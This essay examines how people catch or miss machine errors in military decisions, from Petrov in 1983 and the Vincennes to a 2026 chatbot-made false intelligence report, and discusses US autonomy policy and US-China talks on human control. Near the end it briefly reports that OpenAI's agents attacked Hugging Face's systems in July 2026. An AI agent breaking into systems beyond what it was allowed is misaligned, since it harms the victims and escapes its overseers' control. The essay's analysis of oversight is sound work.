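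A missile from the American Midwest needs about half an hour to reach the Soviet Union. Petrov's superiors would have wanted most of that time to decide how to respond, so he had only minutes to tell them whether the attack was real. After about five minutes he reported a false alarm. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles and that he did not trust the new system, but he also admitted that he had put the odds at roughly even. Ground radars, which detect a missile only after it rises above their horizon, then found nothing. The satellites had probably mistaken sunlight on high clouds for missile exhaust.

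Petrov had more reason to doubt the alarm than he knew, because real attacks are so much rarer than faults. Suppose the chance of an attack on any given night is 1 in 100,000, and the chance of a false alarm from the satellites is 1 in 1,000. Even if the satellites never miss an attack, only about 1 percent of their alarms are real. If an independent radar also never misses an attack, and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving a false alarm at the same moment, then the chance of a real attack rises to about 91 percent when both report missiles. These numbers are invented, but they show why waiting a few minutes for a different kind of sensor can be far more useful than getting a faster report from the first one.

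People disagree about how close the world came to nuclear war that night. Petrov could not launch anything, and his story rests largely on his own recollections. Russia's mission to the United Nations said in 2006 that neither the Soviet Union nor the United States could have decided to use nuclear weapons based on a single source of data. The case is good evidence that a person with a few minutes can catch a machine's error, but weaker evidence that the error would have led to war if he had missed it.

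### The Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Airbus on a scheduled flight to Dubai took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. About seven minutes later the *Vincennes* shot it down, killing all 290 people on board.

The USS Vincennes, which shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, carried Aegis, a combat system that combines radar tracking with missile control. The US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that Aegis worked as designed. The system's recordings show an aircraft that was climbing and sending a civilian identification code, but members of the crew reported an F-14 fighter descending towards the ship.

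Some of the confusion came from how the crew had to use the equipment. An operator probably picked up a military code from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas because he had left his device pointed at the airport while the airliner flew on. The large screens did not show altitude, so the crew had to compare successive readings on a small display to work out whether the airliner was climbing.

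The captain, Will Rogers, decided to fire about 3 minutes 40 seconds after he learned of a possible threat. The crew sent radio warnings but got no reply, and one officer suggested that the aircraft might be a commercial flight. The investigation concluded that stress had probably led people to distort the data, without noticing, to match the attack they expected.

The captain of a nearby frigate, USS *Sides*, followed the same aircraft and judged that it was no threat. He had no more time than Rogers, but his ship was not in the gunfight. His judgement suggests that the information was good enough and that a faster or more accurate radar would not have saved the airliner, though a plain label reading "climbing" might have.

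Waiting to fire was also dangerous. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the American frigate USS *Stark* in the Gulf with two missiles, killing 37 sailors. The *Stark* had not fired in its own defence. Rogers knew about the attack, which gave him reason to demand less proof before firing.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system that can engage missiles and aircraft, and its settings determine the degree of human control. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft.

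The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 23 March. The software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on a radar, so the battery's crew believed they were the target. They had about a minute to decide and fired, killing both airmen. British investigators found that the software's criteria for such a missile were too broad and that the Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. The battery was also waiting for some of its communications equipment, which made it harder for the crew to consult anyone else. The crew had trained to recognise threats in general but not to spot false alarms.

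On 2 April another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. This time the software had reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. According to Scharre's *Army of None*, the crew meant only to ready their launchers, but the system was in automatic mode and fired once the launchers were ready. If so, nobody decided to shoot, which makes this the closest of these cases to the accidents people fear from machine speed.

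In the days between the two shootdowns, the pilot of an American F-16 received a warning that a radar had locked on to him. He fired and hit the radar, which belonged to a Patriot battery. Nobody was hurt. The Patriot system had treated a friendly aircraft as a possible target, the F-16's warning system had indicated an enemy, and the pilot had acted on that warning. A flash war would need many such exchanges in a row between adversaries.

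The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, later reported that Patriot had operated largely automatically and that its crews had learned to trust the software. It also reported that coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights, while Iraq fired only nine ballistic missiles that Patriot had to engage. If the software had mistaken just one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms along with nine real ones, so almost a third of its missile alarms would have been wrong.

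But the same automation probably destroyed all nine real missiles. If crews had taken ten minutes to think about each alarm, they would not have shot down the friendly aircraft, but they would have been too late to stop the missiles.

### The chatbot and the Chinese cargo ship

The newest case involves a language model. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 18 September 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated across the US military in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. The report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

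An analyst at US Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. According to Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’*, the chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence, such as intercepted communications, and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report. The familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product (Schuler, 2026, *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*).

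The military prepared to intercept the ship. Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were getting ready to board when officials looked more closely at the report, found out how the analyst had produced it, and called off the operation.

This account rests entirely on sources CNN did not name, and neither the Pentagon nor the special operations command for the Pacific answered its requests for comment. In the passages of CNN's story quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), four sources describe the plan to intercept, but only two describe the armed boarding party and two the aircraft. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* instead attributes the boarding party and the aircraft to all four, and the headline of TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* refers to "nuclear arms" rather than components.

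CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. Ynet reports that a former senior official told CNN the government's own tools are not necessarily very different from commercial ones. TechRadar says it is unclear what checks the report went through before it reached the operation's planners, and whether the analyst knew that the chatbot had added its own interpretation.

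The analyst's mistake looks like ordinary automation bias. Defense One (2026) cites Wharton research which found that people who use language models spend less and less time checking the results, and follow the model's judgement even when they know it is wrong, which the researchers call "cognitive surrender". Several of CNN's sources said younger analysts were more likely to trust AI tools without enough scrutiny. Defense One also quotes a warning that AI can discourage experienced analysts from using the gut feeling that helps them spot rare exceptions. Petrov described his own decision in similar terms.

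The officials who received the report made a different mistake. They apparently didn't know that a chatbot had supplied the conclusion, so they trusted it as a colleague's work. Training them to be sceptical of machines would have helped only if the document had shown that a machine was involved. The second use of AI, to format the report, didn't check the first answer because it only repeated it in more official language. Checking the claim would have meant comparing it with the manifest itself, just as the Soviet radars provided an independent check on the satellites.

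This incident involved a person using a chatbot, not an agent working through the night, and machine speed is not an obvious cause. No missile was on its way, and the deadline came from the military's own plan. A cargo ship at 15 knots covers about 360 nautical miles in a day, so the military could probably have followed it while somebody reread the evidence. Speed may have contributed indirectly. Officials told CNN that the technology was putting analysts under pressure to produce intelligence faster. "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster," said one source, whose remark also appears in Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*.

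The same source who called the report "entirely false" said that it "almost started a war". That is one person's opinion, and an older case gives some reason to doubt it. In 1993 American intelligence claimed that the *Yinhe*, a Chinese container ship bound for Iran, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons. After weeks of dispute the ship docked in Saudi Arabia, where inspectors found none. China was furious, but there was no fighting. But that inspection followed negotiations, and an armed boarding in the middle of a war would have been riskier. The 1993 case also shows that people can make this kind of mistake without using a chatbot.

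### Time to doubt

| Case | Machine's information | Time to decide | People's response | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet alarm, 1983 | Wrong | About 5 minutes | Petrov rejected it | 0 |
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | Right | Under 4 minutes | The crew misread it | 290 |
| Tornado, 2003 | Wrong | About 1 minute | The crew accepted it | 2 |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Wrong | Probably minutes at most | The crew readied launchers, which fired | 1 |
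| Chinese ship, 2026 | Wrong | Probably hours or more | An analyst accepted it, officials later rejected it | 0 |

Nobody died in the two cases where someone found time to check the machine's output against other knowledge. That fits the argument that haste is dangerous, but time alone was not enough. Petrov had barely a minute more than Rogers. The analyst in 2026 was not under attack and still passed on the error, and the officials who caught it seem to have looked properly only because the operation was about to begin.

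Faster early warning might give people more time to question what they are told, and so could software that checks every claim in an intelligence report against the original documents.

These cases say very little about sleep. The *Vincennes* fired in the middle of the morning, and Petrov made his correct judgement after midnight.

These incidents also give only limited support to the idea that speed widens wars. The destruction of Iran Air 655 was by far the deadliest of them, and Iran did not respond by starting a larger war against the United States. Two weeks later it accepted a ceasefire with Iraq, for reasons that had built up over years. The Patriot crews hit allies, who had no reason to retaliate. A wrong engagement can kill many people without leading to escalation, as long as people have time to choose the response.

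### Errors that nobody counts

Such cases are a poor basis for estimating how often machines cause disasters or people prevent them, because the public is more likely to learn about the disasters. No government can hide the wreckage and bodies of a destroyed airliner, but few people know about an operation that officials cancel, and its records are classified. The public heard about Petrov only in the 1990s, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, and about the Chinese ship only because people talked to CNN months later.

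There are probably more cases like the ship. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* reports that CNN's sources said similar errors had happened before. According to TechRadar, more than 1.3 million people used the Pentagon's GenAI.mil service within five months and sent it tens of millions of prompts. If they sent 20 million, and one prompt in a million led to a dangerously false report, there would have been 20 such reports. Nobody outside the military can say whether the true number is closer to zero or to 200. The Pentagon may not know either, since officials told CNN that different parts of the government use different tools and have no single standard for checking the results.

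The opposite gap, in reports of errors that AI prevented, is at least as large. When software shows a tired officer that an approaching aircraft is an airliner and the officer holds fire, there is no incident for journalists to report. Suppose AI causes 5 serious errors and prevents 20, but the public hears about 4 of the errors it caused and 1 of those it prevented. AI will seem to cause more errors than it prevents, even though it prevented four times as many as it caused.

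Stories about people have a similar bias. Petrov is famous because his doubt was correct. In December 1941, a radar station in Hawaii detected the Japanese aircraft on their way to Pearl Harbor, but the officer who took the call assumed they were American bombers and told the operators not to worry. Like Petrov, he doubted an alarm that seemed implausible. A fair test of human judgement would have to count mistaken doubts as well as correct ones.

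People sometimes draw lessons from an accident before its cause is certain. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* treats a recent shootdown as a warning about automated weapons, because most observers blamed a Kuwaiti Patriot battery. But it also cites a Wall Street Journal report in which anonymous sources blamed a Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter jet. If they are right, the shootdown should be counted as pilot error.

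Civil aviation has dealt with part of this problem by letting crews report near misses confidentially, so investigators hear about mistakes that hurt nobody. A useful record for military AI would also have to include the alarms people rejected, the errors software caught, and the time each decision took. Researchers could then compare fast decisions with slow ones instead of comparing a few famous incidents.

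## What governments let AI decide

The warning about tireless agents is based on the assumption that competition will push people out of military decisions. Official documents support only part of this. The United States already lets machines fire by themselves in some narrow cases, and it wants AI agents in its headquarters as soon as possible. But the United States and China both still promise that people will make the most important decisions.

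### The American rule on autonomous weapons

American policy does not require a person to approve every shot. The main rule, the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further help once someone has switched it on. It can meet the standard if a commander used judgement earlier, for instance in choosing where to use it and for how long.

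The Arms Control Association points out that the directive does not explain what "appropriate levels" means, and Human Rights Watch (2023) called the 2023 revision a missed opportunity to clarify it. According to an annotated copy from CNAS (2023), the phrase has been central to the American position in United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. One definition could hardly suit both a ship's gun and a drone that finds and attacks tanks, but without any definition it is hard to show that a weapon breaks the rule.

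The directive is firmer about procedure. Three senior officials must approve a new autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it before troops receive it. Testers must try it under realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or stop or ask the operator. If the military need is urgent, the deputy secretary can waive the senior review, but not the legal review.

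The directive's exclusions matter more for AI agents, because it does not cover cyber capabilities or systems that are not weapons. An agent that drafts a campaign plan therefore needs no approval under the directive, even if a bad plan could kill more people than a faulty drone. The cyber exclusion matters because a flash war is most plausible in cyber conflict. The laws of war still apply in both cases.

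### Why missile defence is a special case

Some autonomous weapons also need no senior review. A crewed ship or a base may use one, under an operator's supervision, to stop attacks that are too fast or too numerous for people to handle. The weapon may target only objects, such as incoming missiles, and the rules on human judgement and testing still apply.

The case for letting AI defend a ship against missiles is strong. A missile that flies at 300 metres a second and comes into view 30 kilometres away arrives in 100 seconds, and a one-minute discussion among the crew uses 60 percent of that time. The task is also narrow, since the system looks for a fast object heading towards the ship, and engineers can rehearse that situation thousands of times. Even so, Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

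A commander deciding whether to bomb a port faces a different problem, because the decision depends on how many civilians might die, how allies would react and whether the enemy would widen the war. Sensors can't measure these things, the results may take weeks to appear, and nobody can run the same campaign a thousand times to find the software's error rate. The commander also has more time, since an hour of human review takes up about 2 percent of a 48-hour planning cycle. The main reason to let a machine fire at a missile is that a person would be too late, and that reason rarely applies to a campaign.

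The directive has a similar exemption for supervised systems that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels. Under this exemption, a drone boat near an enemy coast could shoot down an approaching drone. The case for delegation is weaker than on a crewed ship, because nobody on board would die if the boat waited. But the drone wargames suggest that the enemy would react less strongly to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft.

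### "Speed wins"

In January 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, adopted an AI strategy with seven leading projects. One, Agent Network, is to develop agents for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Secretary of War Pete Hegseth writes in the strategy that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is how well an AI system's behaviour matches what people want from it.

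When Hegseth talks about speed, he mostly means how quickly the military adopts AI. He wants it to have new models within 30 days of their public release, and he wants monthly reports on how quickly the projects deploy. But a headquarters could install a new model every month and still need three days to agree on a plan. The strategy also calls for measuring "operational cycle-time", which is closer to tempo. The unclassified text does not mention fatigue or human judgement over the use of force.

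In Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth also promises "a wartime approach to people and policies that block this progress". Under the strategy, a monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that is not in a statute. Directive 3000.09 is department policy, so on a literal reading the board could waive parts of it, although the strategy does not mention the directive. The under secretary who sets up the board is also one of the three officials who approve autonomous weapons before development.

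Companies' usage rules are another possible limit. The strategy requires AI contracts to allow "any lawful use", which would stop a supplier from forbidding a legal military use. *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI*, from the European think tank cep, predicts more disputes like the one between the Pentagon and Anthropic over Claude's safeguards, because the Pentagon treats accountability as an operational burden.

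The first public description of Agent Network is more cautious than the strategy. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the agents will "continuously scan" intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds, but will not select or strike targets by themselves. Continuous scanning, which resembles traditional guard duty, is the only part of these plans that clearly depends on endurance.

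Annett and Giordano, in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, nevertheless see the department's AI push as changing who holds decision-making authority. They have a point, because a commander who picks one of five options makes the final choice, but the agents have already discarded all options except those five.

### Approval and judgement

A person can approve a strike without being able to judge it. Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control* (2026) calls human approval of lethal force the standard answer to the question of control, but argues for a different approach. Kahn's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (2025) makes the related criticism that people hand over their thinking to the machine.

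To exercise real judgement, an officer needs time, information that did not come from the software under review, and the freedom to refuse. Directive 3000.09 partly addresses the need for information by requiring weapons to have clear displays and technology that staff can audit. It sets no minimum time for a decision, and its requirements do not cover planning agents.

A low rejection rate can be a sign that approval has become a formality. If software proposes 100 targets, 10 of them wrong, and an officer rejects only 2, at least 8 of the 98 approved targets are wrong. But a low rate alone proves little, because the software might be excellent. The military could test how well officers catch errors by adding some targets it knows to be wrong and counting how many of them the officers reject when given 20 seconds, two minutes or 20 minutes per target. If it measures only cycle times, it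 will not see the errors that a slower, more careful officer catches.

### China's two messages

Chinese military writers expect war to become "intelligentised", meaning that AI will be central to how forces sense, decide and fight. The Chinese government's 2019 defence white paper, *China's National Defense in the New Era*, describes intelligent warfare as "on the horizon". Chen Hanghui of the army's command college, quoted in Kania's 2017 study, went further and expected that people would have to give most decisions to machines after the battlefield singularity.

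Other Chinese experts are less confident. Sam Bresnick of CSET reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) and found many worries about poor data, vulnerable networks and untrustworthy AI. These articles record discussion among military scholars, so they don't show what China's forces have decided to do.

Chinese officials have sounded more urgent about AI since the war in Iran. In September 2026, State Security Minister Chen Yixin wrote that AI had moved from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. Two months later, President Xi Jinping told President Trump that the two countries should ensure AI "always remains under human control", according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US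 relations* (2026).

The two messages are compatible if even a little human involvement counts as "human control". In a 2018 paper for the United Nations talks, China said lethal autonomous weapons have five features: they are lethal, no person controls them at any point in the task, nobody can switch them off, they kill regardless of the target, and they learn in ways that exceed human expectations. Hardly any army would want such a weapon, and China could support banning it while still building autonomous weapons that have an off switch.

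### Does competition force delegation?

Lacey thinks a military that waits for people to decide will lose. Governments are competing to buy military AI. The Belfer Center (2025) cites an estimate that global military spending on AI doubled from $4.6 billion in 2022 to $9.2 billion in 2023. But this spending doesn't show that governments let AI make decisions, because an army can spend heavily on AI that only advises.

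A small game with invented numbers shows what must be true for the argument to hold. Suppose a country gains 5 if it alone delegates a decision to a machine and loses 5 if only its rival does. A country that delegates also loses 3 in expected harm from the machine's mistakes. Each entry is the result for the first country.

| | Rival keeps people in charge | Rival delegates |
|---|---|---|
| Country keeps people in charge | 0 | −5 |
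| Country delegates | 2 | −3 |

The country does better by delegating, whether or not the rival does. The rival reasons in the same way, so both delegate and end up at −3, although both would be at 0 if neither delegated. Scharre and others fear this outcome.

If speed is worth only 2, the trap disappears. The country then gets −1 instead of 0 if it alone delegates, and −3 instead of −2 if the rival has delegated too, so it should keep people in charge whatever the rival does. In this game, competition forces delegation only when the advantage of speed is larger than the harm from errors.

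Whether speed is worth the risk of error therefore depends on the task. Against a missile, a fast decision can save the ship, and errors are rare enough for navies to accept. In a campaign that has to wait for trucks and ships, deciding faster gains much less, and a mistake could start a wider war. Hegseth's sentence about the risks of moving too slowly implies that speed matters more than avoiding errors, but he gives no figures and does not distinguish between tasks. A government that believes him about every task could let AI make decisions for the sake of speed even where speed gains little.

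Project Ploughshares' *Agentic warfare and the role of the human* calls the belief that people will become marginal in war "techno-determinist". States have selfish reasons to keep people involved. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) warns that AI weapons may be unreliable in unfamiliar environments and escalate unexpectedly, and that both problems reduce military effectiveness. Law is another reason. A chapter by the NSCAI, an American government commission on AI, says a human commander should weigh an attack's military advantage against the harm to civilians, and a person should be accountable for what a weapon does.

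These reasons are strongest in peacetime. A government that is losing a war may accept a higher error rate, and the waiver for urgent military need would let the Pentagon quickly adopt such a standard. The game also leaves out the harm that one country's machine does to others. If an unwanted war would mean a loss of 3 for each side, a government that counts only its own loss will delegate too often.

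### Nuclear weapons and cyberattacks

The clearest shared limit concerns nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use them. The agreement is a political statement with no means of checking compliance. It covers only the decision itself, so software could still be used to detect incoming missiles and recommend a response, and a president with full control over the decision could still act on a false alarm. Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute wrote that the agreement mattered, but that both countries seemed to be bringing AI further into nuclear systems.

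In September 2026, Melanie Sisson and Tianjiao Jiang, two members of the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, proposed wider limits in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. Sisson wants only people to have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. An autonomous system might malfunction or exceed its instructions, and the victim could not easily tell whether the attack was ordered or accidental. Her proposal would fill part of the gap that Directive 3000.09 leaves for cyber capabilities.

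Besides the hotline, Jiang proposed similar red lines. He also wants the two countries to define "meaningful human control" together, so that they don't use the term for very different degrees of autonomy. Neither government has endorsed the proposals, according to The Straits Times.

Checking such promises would be hard. Inspectors can count missile silos, but a military could remove an approval step by changing a setting, and its rival might never know. The think tank cep argues that rules on human control need commitments that other countries can verify.

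### The channel between Washington and Beijing

Later that month the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold further talks. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses the term "super intelligence" for the technology. Neither text mentions limits on military use. The governments also agreed to speed up separate work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

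The planned US-China channel for AI incidents may deal more with runaway software than with war. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo suggests that one reason to send a notice would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. Both governments would first have to make companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. Sisson said that an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly.

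A government cannot warn another about an attack it does not yet understand. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face on 11–13 July 2026, but the company did not find that they were probably responsible until 20 July, according to its technical report. If the victim had been a Chinese ministry, American officials could not have explained the attack for a week. They would also need staff on duty at all hours, since 3 p.m. in Beijing is 2 a.m. in Washington in winter.

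Progress since September has been modest. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was still saying only that the two sides had agreed to establish the channel. He expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. China's account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. Days before the meeting, the United States had tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips.
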